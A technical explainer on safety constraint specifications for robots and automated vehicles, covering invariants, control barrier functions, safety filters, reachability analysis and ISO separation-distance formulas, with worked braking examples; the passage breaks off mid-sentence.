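# Safety constraint specifications for robots and automated vehicles: invariants, admissible ranges, priority order and recovery obligations

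## What a safety specification for a physical machine contains

A safety constraint specification is a written statement, precise enough to check, of what a machine may do, what it may not do, and what it must do after a breach. Engineers write these specifications for factory robots, delivery carts, aircraft and driverless cars. A complete specification states which conditions must always hold, what limits the machine must operate within, which constraint takes priority when two conflict, and what the machine must do after it crosses a limit.

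### How a machine moves

Control engineers describe a moving machine with four terms. Its *state* is the set of numbers that fixes its present situation, such as position, heading and speed. A *command*, or input, is what the controller sends to the motors and brakes. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the present state and the command produce the next state. A *disturbance* is any influence outside the controller's choice, for instance a wet floor or a badly placed load. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of control and machine-learning methods, put all four into one line:

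xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here k counts time steps, x is the state, u the command, w the disturbance and f the dynamics. The controller chooses only u, but most safety rules concern x, such as the distance to a person or the robot's speed. The controller can therefore satisfy these rules only indirectly, through commands that take effect later and not quite as planned.

A program can follow a rule against deleting a file by refusing a single command, but a loaded cart at speed will roll on for some distance whatever its controller does. Machines with mass therefore need their own kind of specification. The MiR250, a wheeled delivery robot from the Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots, carries up to 250 kg at up to 2.0 m/s and needs at least 9.5 m to reach that speed, according to its specification sheet (MiR, 2024). Some hospital carts weigh more than 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) when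 loaded, according to *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020) from OSHPD, California's hospital building regulator. At 1.5 m/s, a cart of that weight has about 500 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from ten metres.

Limits in sensing add to the problem. MiR's quick-start guide (2021) warns that the robot detects holes in the floor and descending staircases too late to brake, and tells operators to mark them on the map as forbidden zones. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, explains more generally that a controller acts on an internal model of the world, which can be wrong. For example, an autopilot may treat an aircraft as descending while it is climbing.

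A machine cannot meet all its safety constraints simply by stopping, because it still takes up space. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* reports that in January 2026 a delivery robot from the company Coco halted on railway tracks in Miami and a train wrecked it. In Arizona, another delivery robot stopped in the middle of an armed police operation and stayed until the end, so officers had to change their plan for entering a house. According to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, the robot's owners replied that it had behaved as intended by stopping and waiting. That may well be true, in which case the problem lies in the design.

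### The four parts

HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from Relay Robotics to carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. Suppose such a robot has a specification with four clauses, where d is the distance to the nearest person and v is the robot's speed.

| Part | Clause | Checkable form |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Keep 0.5 m from people | d ≥ 0.5 m at every moment |
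| Admissible range | Drive at no more than 1.5 m/s | 0 ≤ v ≤ 1.5 m/s |
| Priority order | People before property before delivery | Keep the higher-ranked constraint if both cannot hold |
| Recovery obligation | Stop within one second of losing the separation | If d falls below 0.5 m at time t, then v = 0 by t + 1 s |

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at every moment of operation. The states in which it holds make up the *safe set*. An *admissible range* is a numerical interval, or a list of conditions, within which the machine may operate. Invariants and admissible ranges overlap, since an invariant such as "at least 0.5 m" is also an interval. They differ in purpose, because the invariant expresses the outcome people want to protect, while engineers choose the range to give the machine a fair chance of satisfying the invariant.

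A *priority order* ranks constraints to determine which one the machine keeps when it cannot keep both. The hospital robot should scrape a wall rather than a visitor, and abandon a delivery rather than scrape a wall. This ranking is complete, but the *rulebooks* that researchers have proposed for automated cars may leave some pairs of rules tied or uncompared.

A *recovery obligation* is what the machine must do when it breaks a constraint or is about to. It usually includes a state to reach and a deadline. The hospital robot, for example, must come to a standstill within one second. An automated car that cannot continue its trip must reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stopped state.

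The *STPA Handbook* shows how to derive invariants and recovery obligations from hazards. The analyst states a hazard, for example that aircraft violate minimum separation, and inverts it to get the invariant that aircraft must keep minimum separation. The analyst then assumes that the hazard has occurred anyway and writes a recovery obligation: if aircraft violate minimum separation, someone or something must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. Neither constraint mentions a collision-avoidance device. Leveson and Thomas advise against putting solutions into constraints at this stage because analysts may then overlook a better one.

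*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for constraints on a particular controller's commands, including "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E" and one that requires the controller to give the command within F seconds of an event G. If F is one second, a brake command sent after 0.9 seconds satisfies the second pattern, but the hospital robot would violate its own clause, which requires it to be at a standstill within one second, because it would still be rolling then.

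The numbers in the four clauses also depend on one another. A robot that brakes evenly from 1.5 m/s to zero in one second travels 0.75 m. If it starts braking only when a standing person is 0.5 m ahead, its braking time meets the recovery deadline, but it still hits the person at about 0.87 m/s. To keep the invariant, it has to start braking at least 1.25 m away, plus the distance it travels while its sensors and brakes respond. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* explains that the company's robots use their laser scanners to monitor a larger area at higher speeds. The recovery clause applies when no braking distance is enough, such as when a visitor steps out of a side room.

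A recovery obligation also needs an end condition, and the hospital robot's clause has none. In MiR's *Safety functions overview*, every function has a trigger, a reaction and a reset. When a person enters the watched area, the robot stops, and it starts again by itself once the area has been clear for two seconds. When the robot exceeds its speed limit, it cuts power to the motors, applies spring-loaded brakes and stays where it is until someone presses the restart button. The difference makes sense because people often walk in front of robots, whereas a robot above its speed limit probably has a fault that a person should check.

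The idea of attaching such information to a constraint dates back to at least 2001, when Blythe's *Constraints for Active Templates* defined a constraint language for military planners and a program, Constable, that evaluated the constraints. In one example, Constable coloured a field red because the moon would be 0.815 illuminated on the night of a beach landing and the limit was 0.3. The paper listed three further kinds of information about a constraint that a tool might use: its importance; the ranges of values that are allowed, marginal or disallowed; and advice on recovering from a violation.

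That comes close to three of the four parts, but the language supported them only partly. All the extra information was optional. Importance had its own free-content field, and so did the degree of violation. For example, a violation might produce a note when the water was below 60 degrees and a stronger caution below 55. Recovery advice had no field. Constable also checked a constraint only when another tool requested it. That suits a plan on a screen, but an invariant for a moving robot must also hold between checks.

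### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard* constraint permits no violation. A *soft* constraint permits violation at a price. Brunke and colleagues make the distinction exact with a function c that is zero or negative when the rule holds. For the hospital robot, c = 0.5 − d will do. They then distinguish three levels:

- Hard: c ≤ 0 at every time step.
- Probabilistic: c ≤ 0 with probability at least p at every time step.
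- Soft: c ≤ ε, where ε is zero or more and the controller pays a penalty whenever ε is above zero.

The quantity ε is the *slack*. If a person is 0.4 m away, the slack is 0.1 m, and the controller balances the penalty for it against other penalties, such as the one for arriving late. The size of the slack penalty determines how soft the constraint is. The probabilistic level can also be weaker than it looks. With p = 0.999 and ten time steps a second, the rule allows an average of one violating step every 100 seconds.

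Another type of soft constraint limits the expected total of violations over a whole trip. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difference between soft and hard constraints with mobile robots, where a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per trip and a hard constraint requires that the robot never crash into a pedestrian.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision. It recommends soft constraints for preferences, training in simulation, and recoverable violations, such as going slightly too fast. MiR's robots, however, brake to a standstill for overspeed, so the choice depends on what the engineer thinks the violation indicates.

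Hard constraints also have drawbacks. They need an accurate model of the machine, they make it cautious, and they work only if some available command satisfies all of them at once. Engineers call the absence of such a command *infeasibility*, and a controller with only hard constraints then has no valid command to issue. The same review describes a compromise in which the constraint is hard as long as a suitable command exists and otherwise becomes soft, with a penalty for violating it.

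Calling one constraint hard and another soft sets a priority between them. *Funnel Control Under Hard and Soft Output Constraints (extended version)* (2022) considers a robot that must stay inside a box for safety while it follows a moving target point to within a shrinking margin. If the target leaves the box, the robot cannot satisfy both constraints, so it gives up the tracking constraint and stays inside. This does not work when two hard constraints conflict, because neither may be violated.

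### Writing, enforcing and verifying

*Specification* means writing down the constraints, which does not by itself make a machine obey them. *Enforcement* means keeping the machine's commands within the constraints, using a brake circuit, a planner, or a *safety filter*, which changes a proposed command as little as possible so that the constraints hold. Some filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula that limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of its safe set. *Verification* means showing that the machine, or a model of it, satisfies the constraints.

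Mackworth and Zhang (2003), in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, deliberately keep these jobs separate. Their designer models the robot together with its surroundings, specifies the required behaviour, and verifies that the model satisfies the specification. They use different languages for the model and the requirements, on the grounds that a single language powerful enough for both tends to make verification hard. One of their requirement patterns is that whenever condition E holds, condition F must follow within five time units. The hospital robot's recovery clause has the same form. They can also derive the controller from the specification, as a program that enforces the constraints by continually solving for them while it runs, although the proof still covers only the model.

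MiR's person detection shows how much a rule, its enforcement and the evidence of its reliability can differ in one product. The rule is to stop for people. The scanners that enforce it respond to obstacles wider than about 70 mm, whether or not these are people. MiR gives a probability of dangerous failure of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one in 1.4 million hours of operation, as evidence of reliability. It adds that the robot stops within the monitored area if the payload, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor are within specification. A rule written as a hard constraint therefore depends on equipment with a low failure rate and on operating conditions that someone has to maintain, such as a dry floor. Neither the failure rate nor these conditions show whether stopping is the right requirement.

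### The robot in the fire door

Suppose smoke sets off the alarm while the hospital robot is passing through a fire door. People hurry through the same doorway, one of them comes within 0.5 m, and the robot stops within its one-second limit. It is blocking the doorway, so the door cannot close. As long as people keep squeezing past, the separation requirement is still violated, so the robot does not move.

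The machine has met its recovery deadline, and a speed of zero is within its allowed range. The priority order ranks people above property and property above delivery, so it cannot decide between the safety of people brushing past a heavy machine and the safety of patients whom the door should shield from smoke.

Real rules for such robots aim to prevent this situation. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends that local contingency plans account for the risk of robots stopping in front of emergency exits, and Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires steps to ensure that mobile robots do not block them. Under California's more detailed OSHPD policy, a robot should confirm that the way is clear before it enters a doorway, and its cart must not obstruct more than half of the opening or keep the doors from closing completely. The doors may delay closing for a robot for no more than 10 seconds after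 smoke detection, or 20 where the smoke detectors are closer together. A robot that meets a closed fire door must leave a clear zone in front of it and should go to a holding room, but if its own load is on fire, it must stop travelling.

Robots that previously had to stop must thus now move on, unless their cargo is burning. Three years later, the agency's chief fire and life safety officer repeated these requirements in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023), and obstruction of exit routes was still first on the list of concerns. MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* describes a module that passes the fire alarm on to the fleet, and the robots then leave zones that the operator has marked in advance. Hospital staff also seem to want rules set in advance. Tampere University's *Navigating future hospital logistics* describes interviews and observations at a Finnish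 hospital, where participants asked for traffic rules in shared corridors and clear guidelines for emergencies appeared essential.

The robot already in the doorway still cannot clear it without driving while someone is less than 0.5 m away, which its recovery clause forbids. If it obeys the clause, it holds the door open. OSHPD requires the hospital to address what its robots do during a fire alarm and to get approval from the local fire authority, but it does not specify how close to a person a robot may drive to get out of the way.

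## Invariants: conditions that must hold at every moment

An invariant is easiest to check when engineers write it as a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the condition holds and negative when it does not. The hospital robot's separation rule, for example, can be written as h = d − 0.5. The safe set is then the set of states x where h(x) ≥ 0, and its edge is the set where h(x) = 0.

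Because an invariant must also hold at every later moment, control engineers analyze whole sets of states. A set is *forward invariant* under a particular controller if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it while that controller is running. A set is *control invariant* if the motors and brakes can keep the machine inside it, even if nobody has written a controller that does so. No controller can enforce an invariant whose safe set is not control invariant, and many sensible-sounding rules fail this test.

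### Why "do not touch the wall" cannot be enforced

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². It must not touch the wall, so h = d, where d is the distance to the wall.

A robot that brakes steadily at a from speed v stops after v/a seconds and travels v²/(2a). With v = 2 m/s and a = 1 m/s², that distance is 2 m. If the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, it has not hit the wall yet but is already certain to. Even under full braking, it reaches the wall one second later at 1 m/s. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (Shi, Wen and Liu, 2026) credits Fraichard and Asama with introducing the term *inevitable collision state* for such situations.

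*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a critical review of safety proofs in robotics, gives the extreme example of a robot that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. At that instant the rule d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall, still holds, so a theorem that starts by assuming a safe controller exists would also apply to this robot. Kim argues that published safety claims often rest on the same assumption, though less obviously.

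The repair is to require enough room to stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s this function reaches zero 2 m from the wall, when full braking can still prevent a collision. At 1.5 m it is −0.5. The rule now depends on both distance and speed, so a robot moving at 0.2 m/s may come within 2 cm of the wall. When the robot moves away from the wall, the speed term drops out. The same formula gives the 1.25 m at which the hospital robot had to start braking.

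### Nagumo's theorem

To confirm that a set is control invariant, an engineer would seem to have to examine every possible future trajectory. A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 makes this unnecessary, because a machine that moves continuously can leave a set only through its edge. In the form that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give for machines with a controller, the set h ≥ 0 is control invariant if and only if, at every state where h = 0, some available command makes the rate of change of h zero or positive. (The function must be smooth, with a non-zero slope at the edge.)

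Write ḣ for the rate of change of h, and b for the braking command, which cannot exceed a. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate b. For the original rule h = d this gives ḣ = −v. The command b does not appear, so nothing the controller does at the wall can help, and the rule fails Nagumo's test. For the repaired rule,

ḣ = −v + vb/a = v(b/a − 1)

This is negative for gentle braking and exactly zero for full braking. The repaired rule passes, with nothing to spare.

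### The barrier condition

Nagumo's theorem concerns only the edge. A controller that relied on it alone could let the robot run at full speed until h = 0 and then apply the brakes as hard as they will go. A control barrier function spreads the intervention out by limiting how fast h may fall anywhere in the safe set:

ḣ ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive and has the unit 1/s. (Wang and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh.) The value of h may fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge itself, which is Nagumo's condition again. Under this limit h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), where h(0) is its starting value, so it cannot become negative.

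Now put the robot 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, with a = 1 m/s² and α = 1. Then h = 3 − 2 = 1, and ḣ = 2b − 2. The condition is 2b − 2 ≥ −1, so the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. The choice of α sets how early the braking begins:

| α (1/s) | Minimum braking at 3 m and 2 m/s | Distance at which braking must begin at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 m/s² | 6 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m/s² | 4 m |
| 2 | none | 3 m |
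| 10 | none | 2.2 m |

In general the required braking is a(1 − αh/v), which never exceeds a while h is zero or positive. The brakes can therefore meet the condition at every state in the safe set, for any α. Kim calls a function *valid* once someone has checked this against the machine's real actuator limits, and a *candidate* until then.

### The safety filter as an optimisation problem

A planner that knows nothing about the wall may request any command. The safety filter takes the request u_des and solves this problem for the command u:

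minimise ‖u − u_des‖²
subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the actuator limits

For the robot at 3 m, the filter minimises (b − b_des)² subject to 2b − 2 ≥ −1 and b ≤ 1. If the planner requests no braking, the filter outputs 0.5 m/s², but it leaves a request for 0.8 m/s² unchanged.

When the command enters the dynamics linearly, the problem has a squared objective and linear constraints. This is called a *quadratic program*, and a robot's computer can solve it many times a second. Without actuator limits, a closed formula gives the solution, which is the requested command plus the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. Wang and colleagues contrast this approach with filters that do nothing until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set and then take over completely. Such filters restrict the planner least, but if the planner keeps steering back towards the edge, control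 can switch rapidly between the planner and the filter.

### Finding the largest enforceable safe set

A formula is enough for straight-line braking, but engineers usually cannot write down the right h by inspection for a vehicle that can also steer. They want the largest control-invariant part of the original safe set, called the *viability kernel*, which contains every state from which some sequence of commands avoids a violation for ever.

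*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds this set by giving each state a value. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest violation, negative once the violation has occurred. The value V(x) is the smallest l the machine will encounter from state x onward if it chooses the best possible commands. The machine can avoid a violation if and only if V(x) is zero or positive. The robot at the wall does best by braking fully, which brings it to rest at a distance of d − v²/(2a). Its value function is therefore the repaired h, so the repair excludes no state from which braking could prevent a violation.

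For harder cases a program lays a grid over the state space, sets V equal to l at every point, and then repeats the update

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }

until the values settle. Wang and colleagues use a small car on a race track as their example. The car has five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate) and must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so it can never stop. It is safe only where it can keep driving round the track indefinitely. The computed safe set shrinks inward from the track's borders as the speed rises.

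These computations are difficult because the grid is so large. With M points for each of n state variables, it has Mⁿ points (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, 2026). At 100 points per variable, the robot at the wall needs 10,000 points and the car needs 10 billion, and a sixth variable would multiply the car's total by 100. The result is also approximate, since an exact one would need an infinitely fine grid. Because of the grid's size, engineers have mostly done these computations in advance. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and M., 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop, but only for models with two to four state variables.

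Backup methods avoid the grid by simulating one trajectory at a time instead of describing the whole safe set. The engineer supplies a *backup controller*, such as "brake fully", and a small *backup set* in which that controller is known to keep the machine safe, such as "standing still, clear of the wall". While the robot drives, its computer simulates the backup controller from the current state. If the simulated trajectory breaks no rule and ends in the backup set, the current state counts as safe.

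Relying on a backup manoeuvre makes a vehicle cautious. A car that could swerve around an obstacle but has only "brake fully" as its backup must treat many harmless states as unsafe. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, note that the resulting safe set is often small compared with the largest possible one. Their method keeps the backup set but lets an optimiser choose the manoeuvre that leads there. Across 100 trials with a wheeled robot among dense obstacles, it broke no safety constraint and reached the goal more often than the three methods they compared it with. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes a similar change for a quadrotor that has to land in a narrow space. One controller carries the quadrotor away from the backup set and another brings it back, which lets it get much closer to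 its landing point than the standard method does.

### When no command satisfies the condition

A filter may have no valid command even when it has only one invariant to enforce. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two causes. In *intrinsic* infeasibility, the safe set is not control invariant, so no controller could keep the machine in it. In *representational* infeasibility, some controller could, but the chosen h or α makes the condition too strict for the machine to satisfy.

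Their example of a representational failure is a system with a single state variable:

ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu, with u between −¼ and ¼

(Their scale factor is set to 1 here.) The safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Without control, the system drifts outward and slows to a halt at the edge, where the command u = −¼ pushes it back in. The set is therefore control invariant. If h = 1 − x², then h = 0.5 at x² = 0.5, well inside the set. There, h falls at 0.25 per second even under the strongest inward command. With α = 0.5, the condition permits exactly that rate. With α = 0.25, it permits only 0.125, so the filter has no solution, even though the system is in no danger and can stay in the set. Raising α fixes the problem. At α = 3/8, replacing h with 1 − x⁴, which describes the same set, also fixes it.

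For intrinsic infeasibility they use a vehicle between two walls, with position alone as the invariant. Braking does not appear in the rate of change of d, so engineers commonly apply the barrier condition twice. For one wall this gives

b ≥ 2κv − κ²d

where κ plays the part of α. Lin and colleagues start the vehicle too fast and too close to a wall. With κ = 4 it leaves the corridor. Doubling κ to 8 when the filter first runs out of solutions gives it solutions again for a while, and then the vehicle leaves the corridor anyway. So does a vehicle that brakes fully from the start. No tuning can help, because the safe set contains states that nothing can rescue. The cure is to replace the set, using d − v²/(2a) for each wall.

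The robot from the earlier example can fail in both ways under this doubled condition. With κ = 4 and a speed of 2 m/s, the condition requires no braking until the robot is 1 m from the wall, although it needs 2 m to stop. At 0.9 m the condition requires 1.6 m/s², which the brakes cannot supply. With κ = 1 the robot has to start braking at 4 m. If it does, it never needs to brake harder than about 0.74 m/s². But if a door opens and leaves the robot 2.5 m from an obstacle at 2 m/s, the condition requires 1.5 m/s² and the filter has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot half a metre short of the obstacle.

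Lin and colleagues recommend checking that the set is control invariant before adjusting h or α. They also propose measuring the *invariance authority demand*, the ratio of the actuator strength needed at the worst point on the set's edge to the strength available. A set is enforceable if this ratio is at most 1. The demand is infinite for "do not touch the wall", because no brake is strong enough to help a robot that has reached the wall and is still moving. It is exactly 1 for the repaired rule. An engineer who writes that rule with a = 0.8 for brakes that deliver 1 m/s² lowers the demand to 0.8 and keeps a fifth of the braking in reserve.

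The value of h is a poor measure of safety. Lin and colleagues prove that changing a valid barrier function almost arbitrarily at any finite number of interior points can still leave it valid for the same set. In the wall example, h is the distance in metres left after full braking, but in general, logged values of h = 1 on Monday and h = 0.5 on Tuesday do not show that Monday was safer.

Some filters add slack to the barrier condition so that a solution always exists, but Zinage and Bakolas (2025) point out in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* that this removes the safety guarantee. Leaving actuator limits out of the model also hides cases where no achievable input satisfies the condition. In the five simulations of wheeled robots in *Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots* (2026), no robot touched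 the obstacle, but the filter commanded inputs as large as 149, with typical peaks in the tens. The paper acknowledges that these results do not imply feasibility with real actuators.

Kim tested how the choice of condition affects collisions by simulating a disc-shaped robot with inertia among ten round obstacles in a 10 m square, with 100 random trials per setting. One controller required only that the predicted position a moment ahead be free of collision. It crashed in 87% to 93% of trials, even with the speed capped at 1 m/s, although the optimisation problem always had a solution. A doubled barrier condition with gains of 1 or 2 produced no collisions at any speed limit up to 5 m/s, but with gains of 5 it produced collisions in 50% to 82% of trials.

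Kim repeated the test with a robot that can change its velocity instantly and with an arm modelled the same way. Neither collided, and the crude rule did as well as the barrier condition. These machines can always stop instantly, so we can learn little about a heavy cart by testing them.

### Experiments on real machines

Recent hardware tests show that robots can run these filters fast enough. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadrotor made three flights in a netted space with nine cylindrical obstacles, each 0.3 or 0.4 m in radius. Its reference path was a straight line of about 5.5 m through some of the obstacles. Motor torques first affect a quadrotor's position through its fourth derivative, so the method extends the doubled condition to four steps. The filter ran onboard 250 times a second and pushed the quadrotor sideways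 around the obstacles, and the quadrotor then continued towards the goal.

*Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a safety filter on a long robot with many joints. The filter had to keep every segment at least 20 mm from its surroundings, prevent the flexible parts from bending too far and stay within the motor limits. It handled these constraints one after another in repeated passes, with collision avoidance last so that no later correction could undo it. The filter took less than 0.6 ms per control step on average in all three scenarios.

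A barrier function for one point on a robot arm does not protect the rest of the arm, such as the elbow. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) presents a method that checks a finite set of points on the arm's surface and enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points. The paper proves that this is enough to protect the whole body. A seven-joint arm ran the method in changing surroundings.

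Such tests are weak evidence for an invariant. Three successful flights in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Kim points out that even a million successful trials do not establish forward invariance, since the next trial may begin from a state that none of them visited. Experiments can, however, test the assumptions behind the proof.

### What the guarantee depends on

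The proof applies to a model of the machine. If the floor is wet and the robot approaching the wall brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. At 2.2 m from the wall, the filter computes h = 0.2 and classifies the state as safe, although the robot can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

The form of the model matters as much as its numbers. Shi and colleagues show that h = d − v²/(2a), which is exactly right for the robot at the wall, is wrong for a quadrotor. A quadrotor brakes by pointing its thrust away from the obstacle. If the thrust initially points towards the obstacle, the vehicle must turn through 90 degrees before it can begin to slow down. At the turning rate they measured, 3.05 radians per second, this takes about half a second, and a quadrotor moving at 5 m/s covers 2.6 m in that time, which the formula leaves out. In their simulations,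 which totalled 550 episodes, a controller using the stopping-distance formula failed in 15% and 25% of episodes in the two scenarios where this problem arose. Their own barrier function also accounts for the previous command, which determines the direction of thrust, and a controller using it completed every scenario.

Engineers can build in a margin for model errors if they can bound the size of those errors. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports simulations of a humanoid whose safety filter used a simplified model of the body. Without the filter, the left hand passed more than 5 cm into the torso, and with it, the hand stayed clear.

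Measurement error needs a margin too. If the robot at the wall overestimates its distance by 10 cm, h is wrong by 10 cm. If its speed estimate is 2 m/s but its true speed is 2.1 m/s, h is wrong by about 20 cm, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In the cylinder test, an external motion-capture system gave the quadrotor its position 240 times a second, and the obstacle positions were known, but neither is available in a hospital corridor.

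The barrier condition is supposed to hold continuously, but a digital controller calculates a command and holds it until the next calculation. If the controller holds the earlier command of 0.5 m/s² for the robot at 3 m for 4 ms, as at 250 Hz, h ends up about 6 micrometres below the curve that the condition is meant to guarantee. If the computer freezes and holds the command for 1.2 s, h becomes negative and the robot can no longer avoid the wall. Checking only the state at the next sample is not enough, because the machine may leave the safe set and return between samples, as *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns. The usual fix is to tighten the condition by a margin that depends on the sampling interval. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026), this restores the guarantee between samples, provided that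 the filter has a solution at each sample.

Moving people are harder to allow for than any of these errors. When a person walks towards a stationary robot at 1 m/s, the distance d falls by a metre every second, and braking cannot prevent this. The hospital robot's invariant, to stay at least 0.5 m from people at every moment, is therefore infeasible unless the robot can retreat as fast as people approach. Kim notes that any guarantee around moving obstacles needs an assumption about how fast they move. In his simulated crowds of 20 moving obstacles, adding a barrier filter to a learned controller cut collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% of episodes but did not eliminate them, even though the robot could stop instantly.

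One enforceable version requires the robot to be stationary whenever someone is within 0.5 m. A robot that brakes from 1.5 m/s in one second travels 0.75 m before it stops, so it must start braking 1.25 m from a person who is standing still. If people can walk towards it at up to 1 m/s, it must start braking at 2.25 m, because a person could come 1 m closer in that second.

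## Admissible ranges: limits on speed, force, distance and surroundings

The standards for industrial robots assume that people approach at 1.6 m/s, unless a sensor measures their speed. Assuming 1.6 m/s instead of 1 m/s moves the hospital robot's braking point from 2.25 m to 2.85 m, although the robot and its brakes have not changed. Engineers set most numerical limits by combining measurements of the machine with assumptions about people, other vehicles and the surroundings, and an error in either makes the limit wrong.

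### The standards for industrial robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with its tool and surroundings into a working installation. The 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave few details. ISO added the details in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved them into the new edition of Part 2 in 2025.

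Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts. The formulas for the distance between person and robot are now in Annex L, which is *normative*, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body are in Annex M, and the method for measuring contact forces is in Annex N. Annexes M and N are *informative*, meaning they give guidance, but the main text refers integrators to the limits and requires them to measure forces and pressures. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the limits moved into Annex M unchanged. ISO/TS 15066 still exists. ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as a complement to it, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it will eventually become a separate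 standard.

The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now count as collaborative, because safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as on the arm. Part 1 excludes medical robots and service robots that interact with the public, so it does not cover the hospital robot, although the same physics applies to it.

Two of the four ways of sharing a workspace produce numerical limits. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but limits how hard it may be.

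### Speed and separation monitoring

The central quantity is the protective separation distance, S_p. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, it is the smallest distance that ISO/TS 15066 permits between a person and any moving part of the robot that could hurt them. It is a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) calculated the sum for a KUKA robot arm moving at 2.5 m/s. Assuming reaction and stopping times of half a second each gives the same result.

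| Term | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 1 s = 1.600 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 2.5 m/s × 0.5 s = 1.250 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.072 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | neglected |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | neglected |
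| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | neglected |
| S_p | Total | 2.922 m |

The person's own movement makes up more than half of the total, and braking distance adds very little. Stopping time matters because the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, but the value used here looks too long. A robot that brakes evenly from 2.5 m/s and stops within 72 mm needs about 0.06 s, which reduces the total to 2.22 m.

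*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, gives a much smaller separation distance, 0.236 m, for a robot moving at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. This excludes the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. The stopping time and distance do not match well, because braking at a constant rate from 5 m/s to zero in 100 ms takes 250 mm, which would bring the total to about 0.44 m. Integrators can avoid both kinds of mismatch by taking the stopping time and distance from the same measured stop, at the speed and load the robot will have in use.

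The reaction time covers everything between the person's movement and the robot's response, and it must be the worst-case value. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured it for a system that locates people with a camera and a neural network. The robot's controller switched on a light bulb, the vision system detected the flash and then located the person, and timing continued until the robot had slowed to its permitted speed. They repeated this for 300 seconds with each network and used the longest delay. They note that functional safety standards require allowances for hardware faults and communication delays. A 300-second test will probably miss most of these, and they do not present their system as certified. They add that the assumed walking speed rises from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s when the person is within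 half a metre.

### Turning the distance into a speed limit

The protective distance depends on the robot's speed, so an engineer can also solve the formula for the highest speed permitted at the present separation. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes it as

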